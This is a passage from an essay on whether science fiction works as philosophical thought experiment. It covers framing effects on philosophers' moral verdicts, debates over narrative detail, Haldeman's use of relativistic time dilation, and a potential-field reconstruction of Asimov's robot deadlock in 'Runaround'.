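| Philosophy PhDs with competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who saw Push first tended to condemn both it and Switch. Those who saw Switch first often accepted it but still condemned Push. The order affected philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's.

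The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first, but only 46 per cent after seeing Push first. When the experimenters also changed the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70 per cent and 28 per cent.

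Perhaps the philosophers had answered too quickly or didn't know the cases well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to rule this out with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. Across all respondents, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45 per cent when Push did. The order effect was no smaller among philosophers, among those told to reflect, or among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or already had stable opinions about them.

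The same study also tested the effect of wording. Respondents chose between a programme that would save some people for certain and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79 per cent took the gamble when the options described how many would die, but only 32 per cent did when equivalent options described how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. But the earlier result about double effect did not recur. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62 per cent of those who first saw Push or a similar case.

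Critics have questioned what these studies show. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood note that people might learn something from the first case, which would make it reasonable to judge the second differently. Schwitzgebel (2015) thinks experts are unlikely to learn much about such familiar cases in a few minutes. Regina Rini finds it odd that philosophers who know the cases don't just remember their usual answers, and suspects that many had no settled view. The follow-up study asked about this, but Rini replies that people may not like to call their professional opinions unstable. Schwitzgebel accepts that two studies are far from decisive and that most respondents may not have been affected.

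Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing affected both groups overall. The effect looked smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. When each kind of framing was analyzed separately, only describing a gamble in terms of lives saved or lives lost clearly affected the philosophers. Laypeople were also swayed by whether a question mentioned the swimmers an action would save from a shark or the fisherman it would kill.

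These experiments give good reason to distrust a single confident verdict about a moral dilemma, even from an expert. They give much less reason to doubt Galileo's conclusion, which others could check by dropping things. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not test judgements about minds, and they say further research would be needed to find out whether the same effects occur there. If they do, stories are likely to be affected, because an author has to put the events in some order. Čapek's audience meets robots that want nothing before it meets any that have feelings, and it might judge Domin's factory differently if the order were reversed.

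## Is a science fiction story a thought experiment, and does its detail help?

The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments judged cases a few lines long, and changing the order of the cases swayed some of them. *R.U.R.* lasts a whole evening, and its audience watches a marriage proposal, a good deal of comedy and a massacre, any of which could affect what people think of Domin's factory. If the play is a thought experiment, it has a lot of extra detail, and philosophers disagree about whether that detail spoils it.

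### From the laboratory to the novel

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that works of fiction are thought experiments. As Borstner and Todorović present her argument, she first compares thought experiments with laboratory experiments, then compares fiction with thought experiments.

Elgin says that an experimenter isolates what she wants to study and holds fixed anything else that might change the result. A thought experimenter does much the same in words. He fixes the laws of nature and the starting conditions, mentions only the features he thinks relevant, and works out what follows. In both cases someone has to interpret the result, and the interpretation can change when people's other beliefs do.

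Elgin thinks both kinds of experiment teach us by **exemplification**, the relation between a sample and what it is a sample of. A tailor's swatch, for example, exemplifies the colour and pattern of a cloth, but not the size of the suit that will be made from it. Because a sample can differ from its subject in the respects it doesn't exemplify, Elgin says, a model that is strictly false can still give insight. Stevin's imaginary wedge tells us something about how weights balance on real slopes, even though no real slope is frictionless.

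If a short imagined case can do this, Elgin sees no reason why a long one couldn't. Novelists also select and isolate, and they arrange events so that a pattern stands out. McComb (2020) discusses one of Elgin's examples, George Orwell's *1984*, in *Thought Experiments & Literary Learning*. The government in the novel keeps rewriting the historical record to suit itself, and Elgin thinks this helps readers see that a belief isn't justified just because everyone agrees on it.

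The Orwell example works well, because a claim about what justifies beliefs has to cover invented societies too. But the comparison with a swatch also shows how a story can fail as a sample. We can trust the swatch's colour because the tailor cut it from the cloth, whereas a novelist makes her own sample. Customers also know from long custom that the colour matters and the size doesn't, but readers have no such custom for deciding which features of Gethen to carry over to Earth.

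### What the comparison can mean

Egan, in a 2016 paper that Borstner and Todorović discuss, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- People can use stories as thought experiments, or get ideas for thought experiments from them.
- Whatever makes thought experiments a source of knowledge makes fiction one too.
- Works of literary fiction are thought experiments.

Egan accepts only that people can use stories as thought experiments. One of his reasons is that we read the two differently. In a thought experiment, every concrete thing stands for something in an argument. Schrödinger's cat stands for any large object, so a dog would have worked as well. Someone reading a novel finds meaning in how the concrete things connect with each other. Late in *The Left Hand of Darkness*, an envoy from Earth and a Gethenian exile come to trust each other while hauling a sledge across a glacier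 for weeks, and the sledge doesn't stand for any premise about gender. This is a good reason not to call the whole novel a thought experiment, but a weaker reason to deny that readers can learn from it as they would from a thought experiment, because they can enjoy the journey and later ask what would follow if people had no fixed sex.

David Davies argues for a closer connection. He says thought experiments are themselves short works of fiction, so some works of fiction are thought experiments. McComb objects that this doesn't give Davies the conclusion he needs. Every haiku is a poem, but that doesn't make the *Iliad* a haiku. Davies also thinks some novels teach us through mental models. A reader of Henry James, for example, draws on things she knows about complicated relationships but has never put into words. Davies has also pointed out how odd it is that some people distrust thought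 experiments because they are made up, while others defend made-up stories by comparing them to thought experiments.

Roy Sorensen holds that we can read a novel as a thought experiment but that it isn't one, because its many aims dilute any experiment in it. Mach called novelists thought experimenters but believed their thinking strayed too far from reality to produce scientific knowledge.

McComb illustrates the difference with his own reading of Proust. Jealousy keeps intensifying the narrator's love for Albertine, and McComb couldn't get a feel for this until he remembered something similar in his own life. The memory helped him understand the narrator, but it would have been a very bad test of whether jealousy intensifies love, because he looked only for a case that fitted. So whether readers are experimenting depends partly on how they use the book, and even when they are, the experiment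 can be a bad one.

### The case for cutting detail

Currie argues that good thought experiments are reliable because of features that fiction mostly lacks, such as simplicity. *Learning from Science Fiction* (Kind 2022) sets out this argument before replying to it. We don't need to know what Mary, the colour scientist, looks like or dreams about to judge what happens when she first sees a tomato. Even a very spare short story has more detail and style than that, so a reader who reacts strongly to it won't know whether she is reacting to the main idea or to something extra. Telling philosophers' cases with the panache common in fiction would make them worse.

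Borstner and Todorović object that Elgin's comparison relies on experimenters removing confounds, while a story contains many, including emotional language, symbols and subplots. They cite experiments in which people's verdicts on sacrificing someone for the greater good depended on the victim's ethnicity and nationality, and others in which people judged behaviour more harshly when the victim was identifiable. A thought experimenter can avoid both problems by writing "a person", but a novelist has to make the victim someone in particular, and even the name may matter. The New Republic mentions a study in which people responded differently to moral scenarios depending on whether a character's name was stereotypically white or Black American.

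Borstner and Todorović therefore want readers to take the thought experiment out of the story and judge it on its own. They try this on two pieces by Le Guin.

In "The Matter of Seggri", women do all the work that requires education. Men live in castles and train for competitive games, and the winners serve as prostitutes for women who choose and pay them. The women keep men out of their colleges because learning supposedly weakens a man's honour and makes him impotent. After a reform lets men leave the castles, the managers of a pottery still won't hire a man, partly because they think male hormones would make him unreliable. Le Guin also includes the memoir of a man who suffers abuse and betrayal before he escapes the planet.

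Borstner and Todorović reduce this to a paragraph. They imagine a world where women hold all the power and say that men's hormones make them unfit for education and serious work. We know from our own world that this is a bad reason, so why did people ever accept it as a reason for excluding women? They say the conclusion holds just as well without the memoir, though it is less moving.

They seem right about the memoir, but their paragraph has to keep the women's excuses, because the argument depends on those excuses matching the ones that real men gave. Le Guin's longer list helps the argument by making the match closer. Their paragraph could have left out that there are many more women than men, since women might also rule a world with equal numbers. The imbalance does matter if the question is how people would organise a society with so few men. So we can't call a detail irrelevant until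 we have said what the question is.

In the other piece, a satire called "A Modest Proposal: Vegempathy", Le Guin describes in gruesome terms how we uproot, chop and boil plants, and sometimes chew them alive, and she proposes that we live on oxygen instead. Borstner and Todorović take her to be arguing that vegetarians are no better than anyone else, because plants may suffer too. They shorten the piece to the question of whether it would be futile to stop killing animals if plants were just as sentient. It wouldn't be, because farm animals eat far more plants than we would need if we ate plants ourselves. Borstner and Todorović cite an estimate that meat and dairy take up 83 per cent of farmland and provide 18 per cent of our calories.

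They conclude that the emotional language hides a bad argument. It may, but the piece is about three pages long and has almost no human characters, and an essay or a sermon could use the same verbs. The argument fails because it leaves out what cows eat. More detail would have helped here, because someone writing a proper story about a country that believed plants suffer would have had to describe its farms, and might then have noticed the problem.

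### The case for keeping it

Very short thought experiments are mostly a speciality of recent analytic philosophy. *Philosophy Through Fiction*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that Plato and Hume used long allegories and dialogues.

De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the experiments on philosophers' verdicts. If verdicts change so easily with the context, perhaps a case that leaves out the context is missing something philosophically important. They suggest comparing people's reactions to bare and detailed versions of the same case. This is a good idea, but if the reactions differed, we still wouldn't know which to trust.

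They also think that some situations are hard to judge without emotion. Few of us feel much about the people on the tracks in a trolley case. In "33", an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, the machines that have wiped out most of humanity catch up with the survivors' ships every 33 minutes. The survivors' leaders suspect that a passenger ship with 1,345 people aboard is giving away their position, so they destroy it. The pursuit ends and 47,973 people survive. The president keeps the ship's name on a piece of paper as a reminder.

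De Smedt and De Cruz say that this turned out to be the right decision by utilitarian standards, but the writers chose to end the pursuit. The episode is more useful for its uncertainty, which trolley cases leave out. Nobody is certain that the ship is to blame, or even that its passengers are still aboard. In a trolley case, we know that the five will die unless someone acts, and a viewer of the episode may realise how much her verdict on that case depended on this certainty. The episode's uncertainty was apparently partly an accident. In the original script the pilots could see people inside the ship, but the network objected, so the programme showed only an ambiguous movement behind the portholes.

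Schwitzgebel, whom De Smedt and De Cruz interviewed, says we might think very differently about killing one person to save five after watching a full-length film whose hero was the one on the tracks. He thinks we should sometimes set such emotions aside and sometimes trust them. He makes a bolder claim in The New Republic, where he says that in philosophy "the examples are the heart of the matter". But he gives no rule for when to trust the emotion, and a film about one of the five would presumably make us more willing to kill the one.

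De Smedt and De Cruz also claim that fiction lets readers consider more positions than a journal article, because an article has to reach a conclusion. They cite an experiment in which people who had read fiction felt less need for a definite answer than those who had read non-fiction. Their example is Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, about a former penal colony with customs but no laws. Someone who would resist a treatise on libertarianism, the view that others should hardly ever interfere with personal liberty, can go along with the story and see how such a society might work.

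The details of Heinlein's novel are revealing. A familiar problem for libertarians is that today's fortunes owe something to past slavery and theft. Heinlein's colonists avoid this because they or their recent ancestors all arrived as convicts and started out equal, so the novel can't show that the arrangement would be just in a country with a longer history. The narrator also explains that murder is rarely a problem, because either the victim deserved it or his friends will kill the murderer. This raises the question of what happens to people without friends, which a reader of the abstract theory might not have considered.

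A long novel can still leave out the details that its thought experiment depends on. In Jack Vance's *The Languages of Pao*, a ruler's adviser creates soldiers, engineers and merchants by teaching people specially designed languages. De Smedt and De Cruz note that the novel contains almost no examples of these languages. Readers learn a lot about the planet's politics but can't see how a grammar would make anyone warlike.

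### An alien without eyes

Kind makes two replies to Currie. The first is that famous thought experiments also contain details that could sway people. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, you wake up connected to an unconscious violinist who needs the use of your body for nine months. Someone who hated their violin lessons might react differently from someone who loves a violinist. Kind thinks philosophers guard against this well enough, and that readers of fiction could too. Her view of philosophers seems optimistic given the results on order effects, and a novel has many more details to guard against.

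Kind's other reply, which draws on Andy Weir's *Project Hail Mary*, is better. In the novel, an astronaut meets Rocky, an alien engineer whose species has no eyes and finds its way by sound and vibration. Kind reads the book as an extended thought experiment about what kind of civilisation such creatures would build, including how they would do science and reach space. She thinks she would have understood much less about this civilisation from a brief description.

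One episode supports her. Rocky's planet has a thick atmosphere and a strong magnetic field, so radiation from space doesn't reach the ground. His people never discovered radiation, and it kills almost all of his crew on their way to another star. A reader can check most of these steps against physics, and can also question them. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity when uranium salts darkened a photographic plate. A species without eyes would have no photography, but it might have found radioactivity some other way. "Imagine intelligent aliens who can't see" contains none of this, and most people would not have worked it out for themselves.

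Rocky is also funny, loyal and very good at his job, and readers tend to love him. None of these traits follows from having no eyes. A reader who finishes the novel believing that intelligent aliens would want to cooperate with us got that belief from Weir's choice of character, and the careful physics may make it seem better supported than it is.

A philosopher who commented on Kind's post compares a thought experiment to a surgical tool, because it targets one belief, and science fiction to travel, because it gives us a new perspective on our values. He also suggests that counterexamples are usually better when they are minimal, whereas arguments from analogy benefit from details that strengthen the analogy. Le Guin's story about Seggri fits this suggestion, because the excuses are the details that create its analogy.

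### Is writing a story a way of arguing?

Most of this debate concerns finished stories, but Uckelman (2024) argues in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology* that writing a story is itself a kind of argument. A storyteller introduces characters who want something and has other characters try to stop them, much as a philosopher sets out a problem, argues towards a conclusion and deals with objections. In a good story, the characters' motives serve as premises, and every action must make sense given those motives. The writer must not introduce something without preparation just when the plot needs it, as Tolkien would have done if Gandalf had first appeared in time to fight the Balrog.

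This describes good plotting well, but a character's consistency doesn't prove anything else. Uckelman says that the protagonist and antagonist argue for contradictory conclusions and that the ending decides between them. At the end of *The Lord of the Rings*, the villain Sauron loses because Gollum falls into a volcano with the Ring, which defeats Sauron without refuting him. In a philosophy paper, the losing side is supposed to lose because its reasons are worse.

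Uckelman is more convincing about discovery. John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. We can theorise about this for a long time, she says, but anyone describing a society built that way must face its practical problems. A story may also start from a premise that its author could never defend in a journal. To explain why anyone should trust the results, she says that false premises can still have interesting consequences, and that a story may be like a diagram that helps a mathematician find a proof but doesn't appear in it.

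Cameron (2021) makes a similar point in *Philosophy through Science Fiction*, quoting the philosopher David Baker, who writes a story when he has only a question and an essay when he has an answer. Cameron thinks philosophy is more about the questions, and that science fiction can prompt new ones by having us consider outlandish possibilities. Currie could agree with all of this, because it concerns finding ideas rather than justifying them. Writing a story also doesn't guarantee that its author will notice what is wrong with the premise. Le Guin wrote a whole novel about Gethen, and Lem still found gaps in its account of kemmer.

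### What a detail can do

Both sides of this dispute have good examples, mostly because they are talking about different sorts of detail. The argument depends on some details, so the conclusion no longer follows if we change them. Others reveal an assumption that was hidden in a shorter version. Many only change how the reader feels about the conclusion, without affecting whether it follows.

Sören Häggqvist has proposed a general form for thought experiments, which Uckelman sets out. It makes the idea of carrying an inference more exact:

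1. Situation C is possible.
2. If theory T is true, then W would be true in C.
3. W would not be true in C.
4. So T is false.

The question of whether Čapek's first robots are slaves fits this form. T is the theory that slavery is wrong only because it frustrates what people want, C is Domin's factory, and W is the claim that the factory wrongs nobody. The inference depends on the robots' lack of desires, because if they wanted to leave, T would no longer imply W. It doesn't depend on the factory being on an island. Uckelman thinks this form is too narrow for most stories, which don't set out to refute a theory. But we can also test a conditional by changing a detail and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If Rocky's planet had a thin atmosphere, radiation would reach the ground, and it would be hard to explain why his people had never noticed it.

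A description of a character's thoughts can also support an inference. Fisher, in *In defence of fictional examples*, discusses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea that people can suffer an injustice because they lack the concept to understand what is happening to them. Fricker used the real case of Carmita Wood, who suffered sexual harassment before people had a name for it. A critic replied that Wood may have understood her situation perfectly well. An author can prevent this objection to a fictional case by describing the character's thoughts clearly enough.

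Fisher illustrates hidden assumptions with the ticking bomb case, which the philosopher Katherine Furman has criticised. The police have caught a terrorist, and only torture will make him reveal a plot in time to save many lives. Many people conclude that torture is permissible in principle. But the case assumes that torture would make him tell the truth, when real victims often say anything to make it stop. A novel that followed the interrogation and its false leads could make readers notice this assumption. A thriller could just as easily have the suspect tell the truth within five minutes, so detail helps only if it is the right detail.

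*R.U.R.* contains an easily missed detail of this kind. The bare idea that artificial workers with feelings would turn on their makers rests on the assumption that the workers could manage without them. Čapek's robots can't reproduce, and Helena has burned the only instructions for making more. By the time the robots understand this, they have killed everyone who might have known how to make them, and they beg the one surviving man to rediscover the secret. A spectator might reasonably conclude that robots who wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep their makers alive, at least until they could replace them.

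A second story can expose an assumption in the first. Bernard Williams argued that living forever would become unbearably boring. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in another of Čapek's plays, who is tired of life after several centuries. De Smedt and De Cruz compare her with Carlisle Cullen, a vampire of about the same age in Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight* novels, who still enjoys being a doctor. A contented vampire in a novel doesn't prove Williams wrong, but Meyer's vampires also have families, music and hunting, so a reader may wonder whether Elina is bored because of how long she has lived or because of how she has spent the time.

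The president's piece of paper in *Battlestar Galactica* probably only moves us. Someone might object that it makes them realise that even a right decision can leave something to regret, but they can state and consider that thought without the piece of paper. If they can state only that the scene was sad, their sadness was not a reason to accept any conclusion.

### Can a reader tell?

Readers can test a detail by changing it and seeing whether the conclusion still follows, which is close to Dennett's advice to "turn the knobs." Writing the argument down first helps, as Norton would do. But this test requires readers to notice what is influencing them, and philosophers who called themselves experts on trolley cases were no better than others at resisting the influence of the order in which they saw the cases. Borstner and Todorović worry that people who extract a thought experiment from a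 novel will mostly extract the one that confirms what they already believe.

An anonymous reviewer of their paper raised another difficulty, that a reader who already knows which details are morally relevant doesn't need the thought experiment, because she already has the knowledge it was supposed to give her. This doesn't seem to follow, because a juror can know that the defendant's whereabouts are relevant and his haircut isn't without knowing whether he is guilty.

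Gartner, whom Borstner and Todorović quote, doubts that there is a right amount of detail. In a sparse case, each feature we add could change the verdict. If the author has filled in everything, readers can only confirm what the author thinks. This is a good objection to relying on a single version, but less of a problem when comparing several, as De Smedt and De Cruz recommend. However, Borstner and Todorović say that few studies have looked at the verdicts people reach after reading fiction.

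Readers can test the details a story includes more easily than those it omits. A reader can imagine a different atmosphere for Rocky because Weir mentions it, but she has to think of the cows in "Vegempathy" herself. Lem could see what was missing from kemmer because he knew how couples live. When a story describes a mind unlike any we have met, we may not know enough to notice what the author left out.

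## What can be learned from two stories, one about relativity and one about robots?

We notice what an author left out more easily when we can work out part of the story ourselves. In Joe Haldeman's novel *The Forever War* (1974), Einstein's special theory of relativity determines how much time passes for the soldiers. In Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), a robot gets caught between two of its rules, and we can check most of what happens to it with a few lines of algebra.

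### Einstein's train

*The Forever War* (Wiltsche 2019) compares Haldeman's novel of the same name with one of Einstein's thought experiments. Special relativity starts from the principles that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed in a straight line, and that light travels at the same speed, *c*, for all of them.

Suppose there is a flash of light at each end of a moving train. A woman standing beside the track, exactly halfway between the flashes, sees them at the same instant. The light covered equal distances at equal speeds, so she concludes that the flashes happened at the same time. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash and away from the rear one, so the light from the front reaches him first. He is equally far from both ends of the train, and light travels at the same speed for him too, so he must conclude that the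 front flash happened first. Both are right, because whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving.

Physicists can also derive this from the equations that convert one observer's measurements into another's. But Wiltsche points out that textbooks nearly always begin with the train. A student can manipulate the symbols correctly without knowing what they stand for, whereas someone who has pictured the train can apply the same idea to a pair of cars. That person has what Wiltsche calls **physical understanding**, a grasp of what a theory's concepts mean and why its immediate consequences follow. Norton could reply that the train is itself an argument, and that the picture only helps us follow it.

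### Slow clocks

The novel depends on another consequence of relativity, **time dilation**. Wiltsche explains it with an imaginary clock in which a pulse of light bounces between two mirrors a distance *L* apart. When the clock is at rest, each tick takes 2*L*/*c*. If it flies past us sideways at speed *v*, the light follows a longer, slanting path. The light can't go any faster to make up for this, so we measure a longer tick. Call it *T*. In half a tick the light travels *cT*/2 while the clock moves *vT*/2 sideways, so by Pythagoras's theorem

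(*cT*/2)² = *L*² + (*vT*/2)²

Solving for *T* gives the old tick, 2*L*/*c*, multiplied by a factor called gamma:

γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Everything else aboard, including ageing, must slow down by the same factor. Otherwise the crew could compare their bodies with the clock and discover that they were moving, which the first principle rules out.

At 0.99*c*, *v*²/*c*² is 0.9801, so γ is 1/√0.0199, or about 7.1. One year aboard the ship is about 7.1 years on Earth. At 0.999*c*, the crew age only about 16 days in an Earth year. While the ship flies steadily, the crew would also measure Earth's clocks as slow. But the ship has to turn round to come home and Earth doesn't, so the crew have aged less than people on Earth when they return.

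In the 1970s, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tested this by keeping short-lived particles called muons circling at 0.9994*c*, where γ is about 29. The muons lasted about 29 times as long as muons at rest.

### A soldier comes home

Haldeman had a physics degree when the US Army drafted him and sent him to Vietnam, where he was severely wounded. His hero, William Mandella, also has a physics degree and is conscripted into an interstellar war in 1997. Ships travel to the front by jumping between objects called collapsars, but they have to cross light-years of ordinary space to reach one. When Mandella returns from his first mission, he has aged less than two years, and the date is 2007. This is possible, but it requires an average time-dilation factor (γ) above five, so he must have travelled at more than 98 per cent of the speed of light for most of the time.

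By 2458 Mandella commands soldiers who had to learn twentieth-century English to talk to him. His lover, Marygay Potter, is his last link with the Earth he knew, and the army sends them to different parts of the galaxy. Even if both survive the fighting, one will probably be half a century older than the other, or already dead, by the time they could meet again.

Čapek could decide what his robots would want. Haldeman had less freedom, because he could not send Mandella across light-years of ordinary space and bring him home to his own decade without getting the physics wrong. Relativity predates the novel, and the experiments that support it are independent of Haldeman's story.

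But Haldeman "simply stipulates" time dilation, as Wiltsche says, so a reader who knows only the novel couldn't explain why it happens. Wiltsche thinks the book instead offers **existential understanding**, a grasp of how a theory's consequences would affect people's feelings and their lives together. Readers have to recreate Mandella's grief from their own partings, so they could learn very little from the novel if he were replaced with Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, whereas Einstein's passenger could be replaced with a measuring instrument and nothing would be lost.

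Wiltsche quotes a real Vietnam veteran, Larry Heinemann, who felt on his return that "this was not my country, not my time". For Mandella this would be literally true, and Wiltsche says the novel lets us understand how much stronger his feeling must be. That conclusion seems hasty. We can use relativity to calculate how many years Mandella loses, but we have no theory of how alienation grows with the number of years, and it might level off. Someone who comes back after four centuries may not expect anything to be familiar, and might settle in as immigrants do. Haldeman has also made the future Earth a horrible place, where the state rates people's importance when they turn seventy and denies medical care to anyone who scores zero, so Mandella might have felt just as alienated after a month away.

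The notes to Haldeman's interview on the podcast The Worldshapers describe the novel's central idea as a metaphor for his experience of Vietnam. On that reading, we can check the novel against real veterans' experiences, but relativity is only a way of expressing what they felt.

The novel better supports a more practical conclusion. SF Encyclopedia's *Haldeman, Joe* notes that soldiers who jump too far risk going into battle with antiquated weapons. This follows from γ and the plausible assumption that the enemy's engineers keep working while the fleet is on its way, yet many people who know the formula have probably never thought of it.

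The collapsars are less secure, because the novel gives the travel time between them as "exactly zero". Einstein's train shows that if a ship enters one collapsar and leaves a distant one at the same moment for one observer, then for some other observers it comes out before it went in. SF Encyclopedia describes the jumps as instantaneous only for the crew, so "zero" could mean zero by the ship's own clock. The point about weapons holds on either reading.

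### The robot that wouldn't come back

Asimov had no tested theory of robots to constrain him, so he invented some rules. According to Roger Clarke, he formulated the Three Laws of Robotics with Campbell in 1940, and they first appeared publicly in "Runaround". He wanted his robots to be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". In slightly shortened form, the laws are:

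1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are at a mining station on the sunlit side of Mercury. They need selenium to repair the equipment that keeps the station cool, so Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a pool of it seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy hasn't returned. Donovan tracks him by radio and finds him circling the pool. When the men get close enough to talk to him, he sings Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away.

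Powell works out what has happened. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron, and Speedy is mostly iron. He is also an expensive model, so his makers strengthened the Third Law in him. But Donovan gave the order casually, which weakened the Second Law. The two laws exactly balance at a certain distance from the pool.

### The plot in symbols

We can turn Powell's explanation into a formula, though this is a reconstruction. Asimov gives no equation and speaks only of "potentials" in the robot's brain. Let *r* be Speedy's distance from the centre of the pool in miles. The order pulls him in with a constant strength *a*, and self-protection pushes him away with strength *b*/*r*, which grows as he gets closer. The two are equal when *b*/*r* = *a*, so the balance is at

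*r* = *b*/*a*

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 6, Speedy stops three miles from the centre. At two miles the push is 3, which exceeds the pull and sends him back out. At four miles the push is 1.5, so the pull brings him back in. The balance is therefore stable, and he never reaches the selenium.

Donovan suggests driving Speedy away from the pool with oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated. This increases *b* in the formula. If *b* rises from 6 to 8, the balance moves from three miles to four, and it moves back when the gas drifts away, as happens in the story. Powell realises that changing the strength of either rule only moves the point of balance, so he brings in the First Law. He walks out into sunlight that will soon kill him and calls for help. Speedy hesitates, then carries him to safety. Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost",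 and Speedy returns in 42 minutes.

Writing the plot down shows its assumptions. Speedy gets stuck only because the Second and Third Laws act as weights. If the laws were a strict ranking, as they are when read literally, the Second would always override the Third and he would have walked into the gas. The rescue works only if the First Law outweighs both of the others, and Powell isn't sure that it will.

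The formula also has a fault. Because *b*/*r* grows without limit near the centre, no order could bring Speedy all the way there. But he only has to reach the edge of the pool. If the edge is half a mile from the centre, the push there is 12, and he will get the selenium if the order is stronger than that.

The formula also doesn't explain why Speedy circles. Powell says that Speedy follows a circle because he stays where the potentials balance, but every point at the right distance is equally good, so once he had reached one he would have no reason to leave it. Something would also have to push him sideways. This is plausible, because *G-MAPP* (2026), a paper on robot motion, says that robots steered by velocity fields, which give a direction and speed for every position, can spiral into a loop and never reach their goal.

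### Robots that really got stuck

In the 1980s, engineers began to steer real robots roughly the way Powell describes, using **potential field methods**, in which the target attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Koren and Borenstein, 1991) describes a robot called CARMEL. Its target pulled it with constant force, like Donovan's order, and obstacles pushed it away with a force that fell with the square of the distance. If Speedy's danger worked that way, he would stop at √(*b*/*a*) instead of *b*/*a*, and the balance would still be stable. The exact formula for the push matters little, provided the push grows as the robot approaches and eventually exceeds the pull.

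Koren and Borenstein list four problems they consider inherent in the method. Robots can get trapped in dead ends and may fail to pass through a doorway. They can also swing from side to side near obstacles, and in a narrow corridor this ended in a collision. The two engineers gave up the method altogether.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, still teach the potential field method because it is simple and fast, but they warn that a robot can stop where the forces cancel. One remedy is to give the robot a small random nudge. In most of their examples an obstacle stands between the robot and its goal, whereas Speedy's danger is at the goal itself. *Smooth Path Planning with Subharmonic Artificial Potential Field* (2024) describes a closer match, in which a robot can stop short of its destination when an obstacle is nearby, mainly because the attraction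 is too weak there.

A careful reader of "Runaround" in 1942 could have learned that if a machine weighs an order against a danger that grows as it approaches its goal, and the danger outweighs the order at the goal, the machine will stop short. The reader could also have learned that two sensible rules can together leave a job undone. Plumer suspects that any factual knowledge we owe to a story's being fictional comes largely from supposing something, and this knowledge fits his description well.

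A reader could not have learned from Asimov's story whether anyone would build such machines. We know from Koren and Borenstein that people did. Nor could a reader have learned how often the machines would fail, because Asimov could have made Speedy fail every time or never. To find the failure rate, someone has to count the failures. *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise* (2026) reports one set of simulated navigation tests in which fixed potential fields solved 55 per cent of the problems, and other ways of combining the same goals did better. That figure applies only to those tests.

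### What the formula leaves out

The formula has a low *a* and a high *b*, but doesn't show why. The manufacturer had a good reason to make an expensive robot cautious, and Donovan had no reason to sound urgent about a routine errand. Neither made an obvious mistake. An engineer who reads the story might learn to ask who sets each weight and whether they know about the other weights.

The formula *b*/*a* also leaves out what Speedy knows. The men will die without the selenium, so the First Law ought to have sent him straight through the gas, but Donovan told him only that they needed some. The story therefore depends on Speedy not knowing what his orders are for.

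When Powell walks into the sunlight, an old, slow robot also comes to save him. He orders it to stop, but it keeps coming because the First Law outranks his order. The law is strong enough to save Powell's life, but that also means he can't switch it off, which might matter more to a robot designer than the original deadlock.

Someone who started from the formula would have had little reason to look for any of these points. No conclusion depends on the singing, however, and it may even mislead readers into expecting a machine with conflicting rules to behave so strangely that everyone notices.

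### Imaginable and possible

In *Fact, Fiction and Fantasy*, the philosopher Ben Blumson argues that we can gain only modal knowledge from fiction as fiction, because we learn from it by imagining, and by imagining we can learn only what is possible or necessary. He learned from Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* that an anarchist utopia is possible, but he could not have learned from it that one exists. He sets aside what we learn by taking a novelist's word about real events, because we could have learned the same from a memoir.

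Blumson's notion of modal knowledge is broad. If we can't imagine a story's premise without its ending, we may conclude that the ending has to follow. He thinks this is true of *Animal Farm*, in which a revolution by farm animals ends in dictatorship. A reader who also knows that the Russian Revolution was of the same type can infer how it ended. Similarly, someone who has understood "Runaround" and knows how CARMEL steers can infer that CARMEL may get stuck. Blumson also thinks hard science fiction can teach us what is physically possible, because its premises include physics.

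However, failing to imagine an alternative is weak evidence that there isn't one. The other animals could presumably have overthrown Orwell's pigs, even if few readers think of it. Many readers of "Runaround" probably felt that Speedy was bound to go round in circles, though Powell's explanation implies only that he would stop. The algebra is a better guide to what follows than this feeling.

Imagining something doesn't prove that it is possible, either. A story about a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number could read perfectly well, though Euclid proved that there isn't one. Blumson accepts that there are stories like this, such as Graham Priest's "Sylvan's Box", which is about a box that is empty and also has something in it. Blumson also points out that we can imagine discovering that water isn't made of hydrogen and oxygen, though many philosophers think that if water is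 made of them, it could not have been anything else. He leaves the problem for another occasion, and allows that imagining a thing may be only fallible evidence that it could exist.

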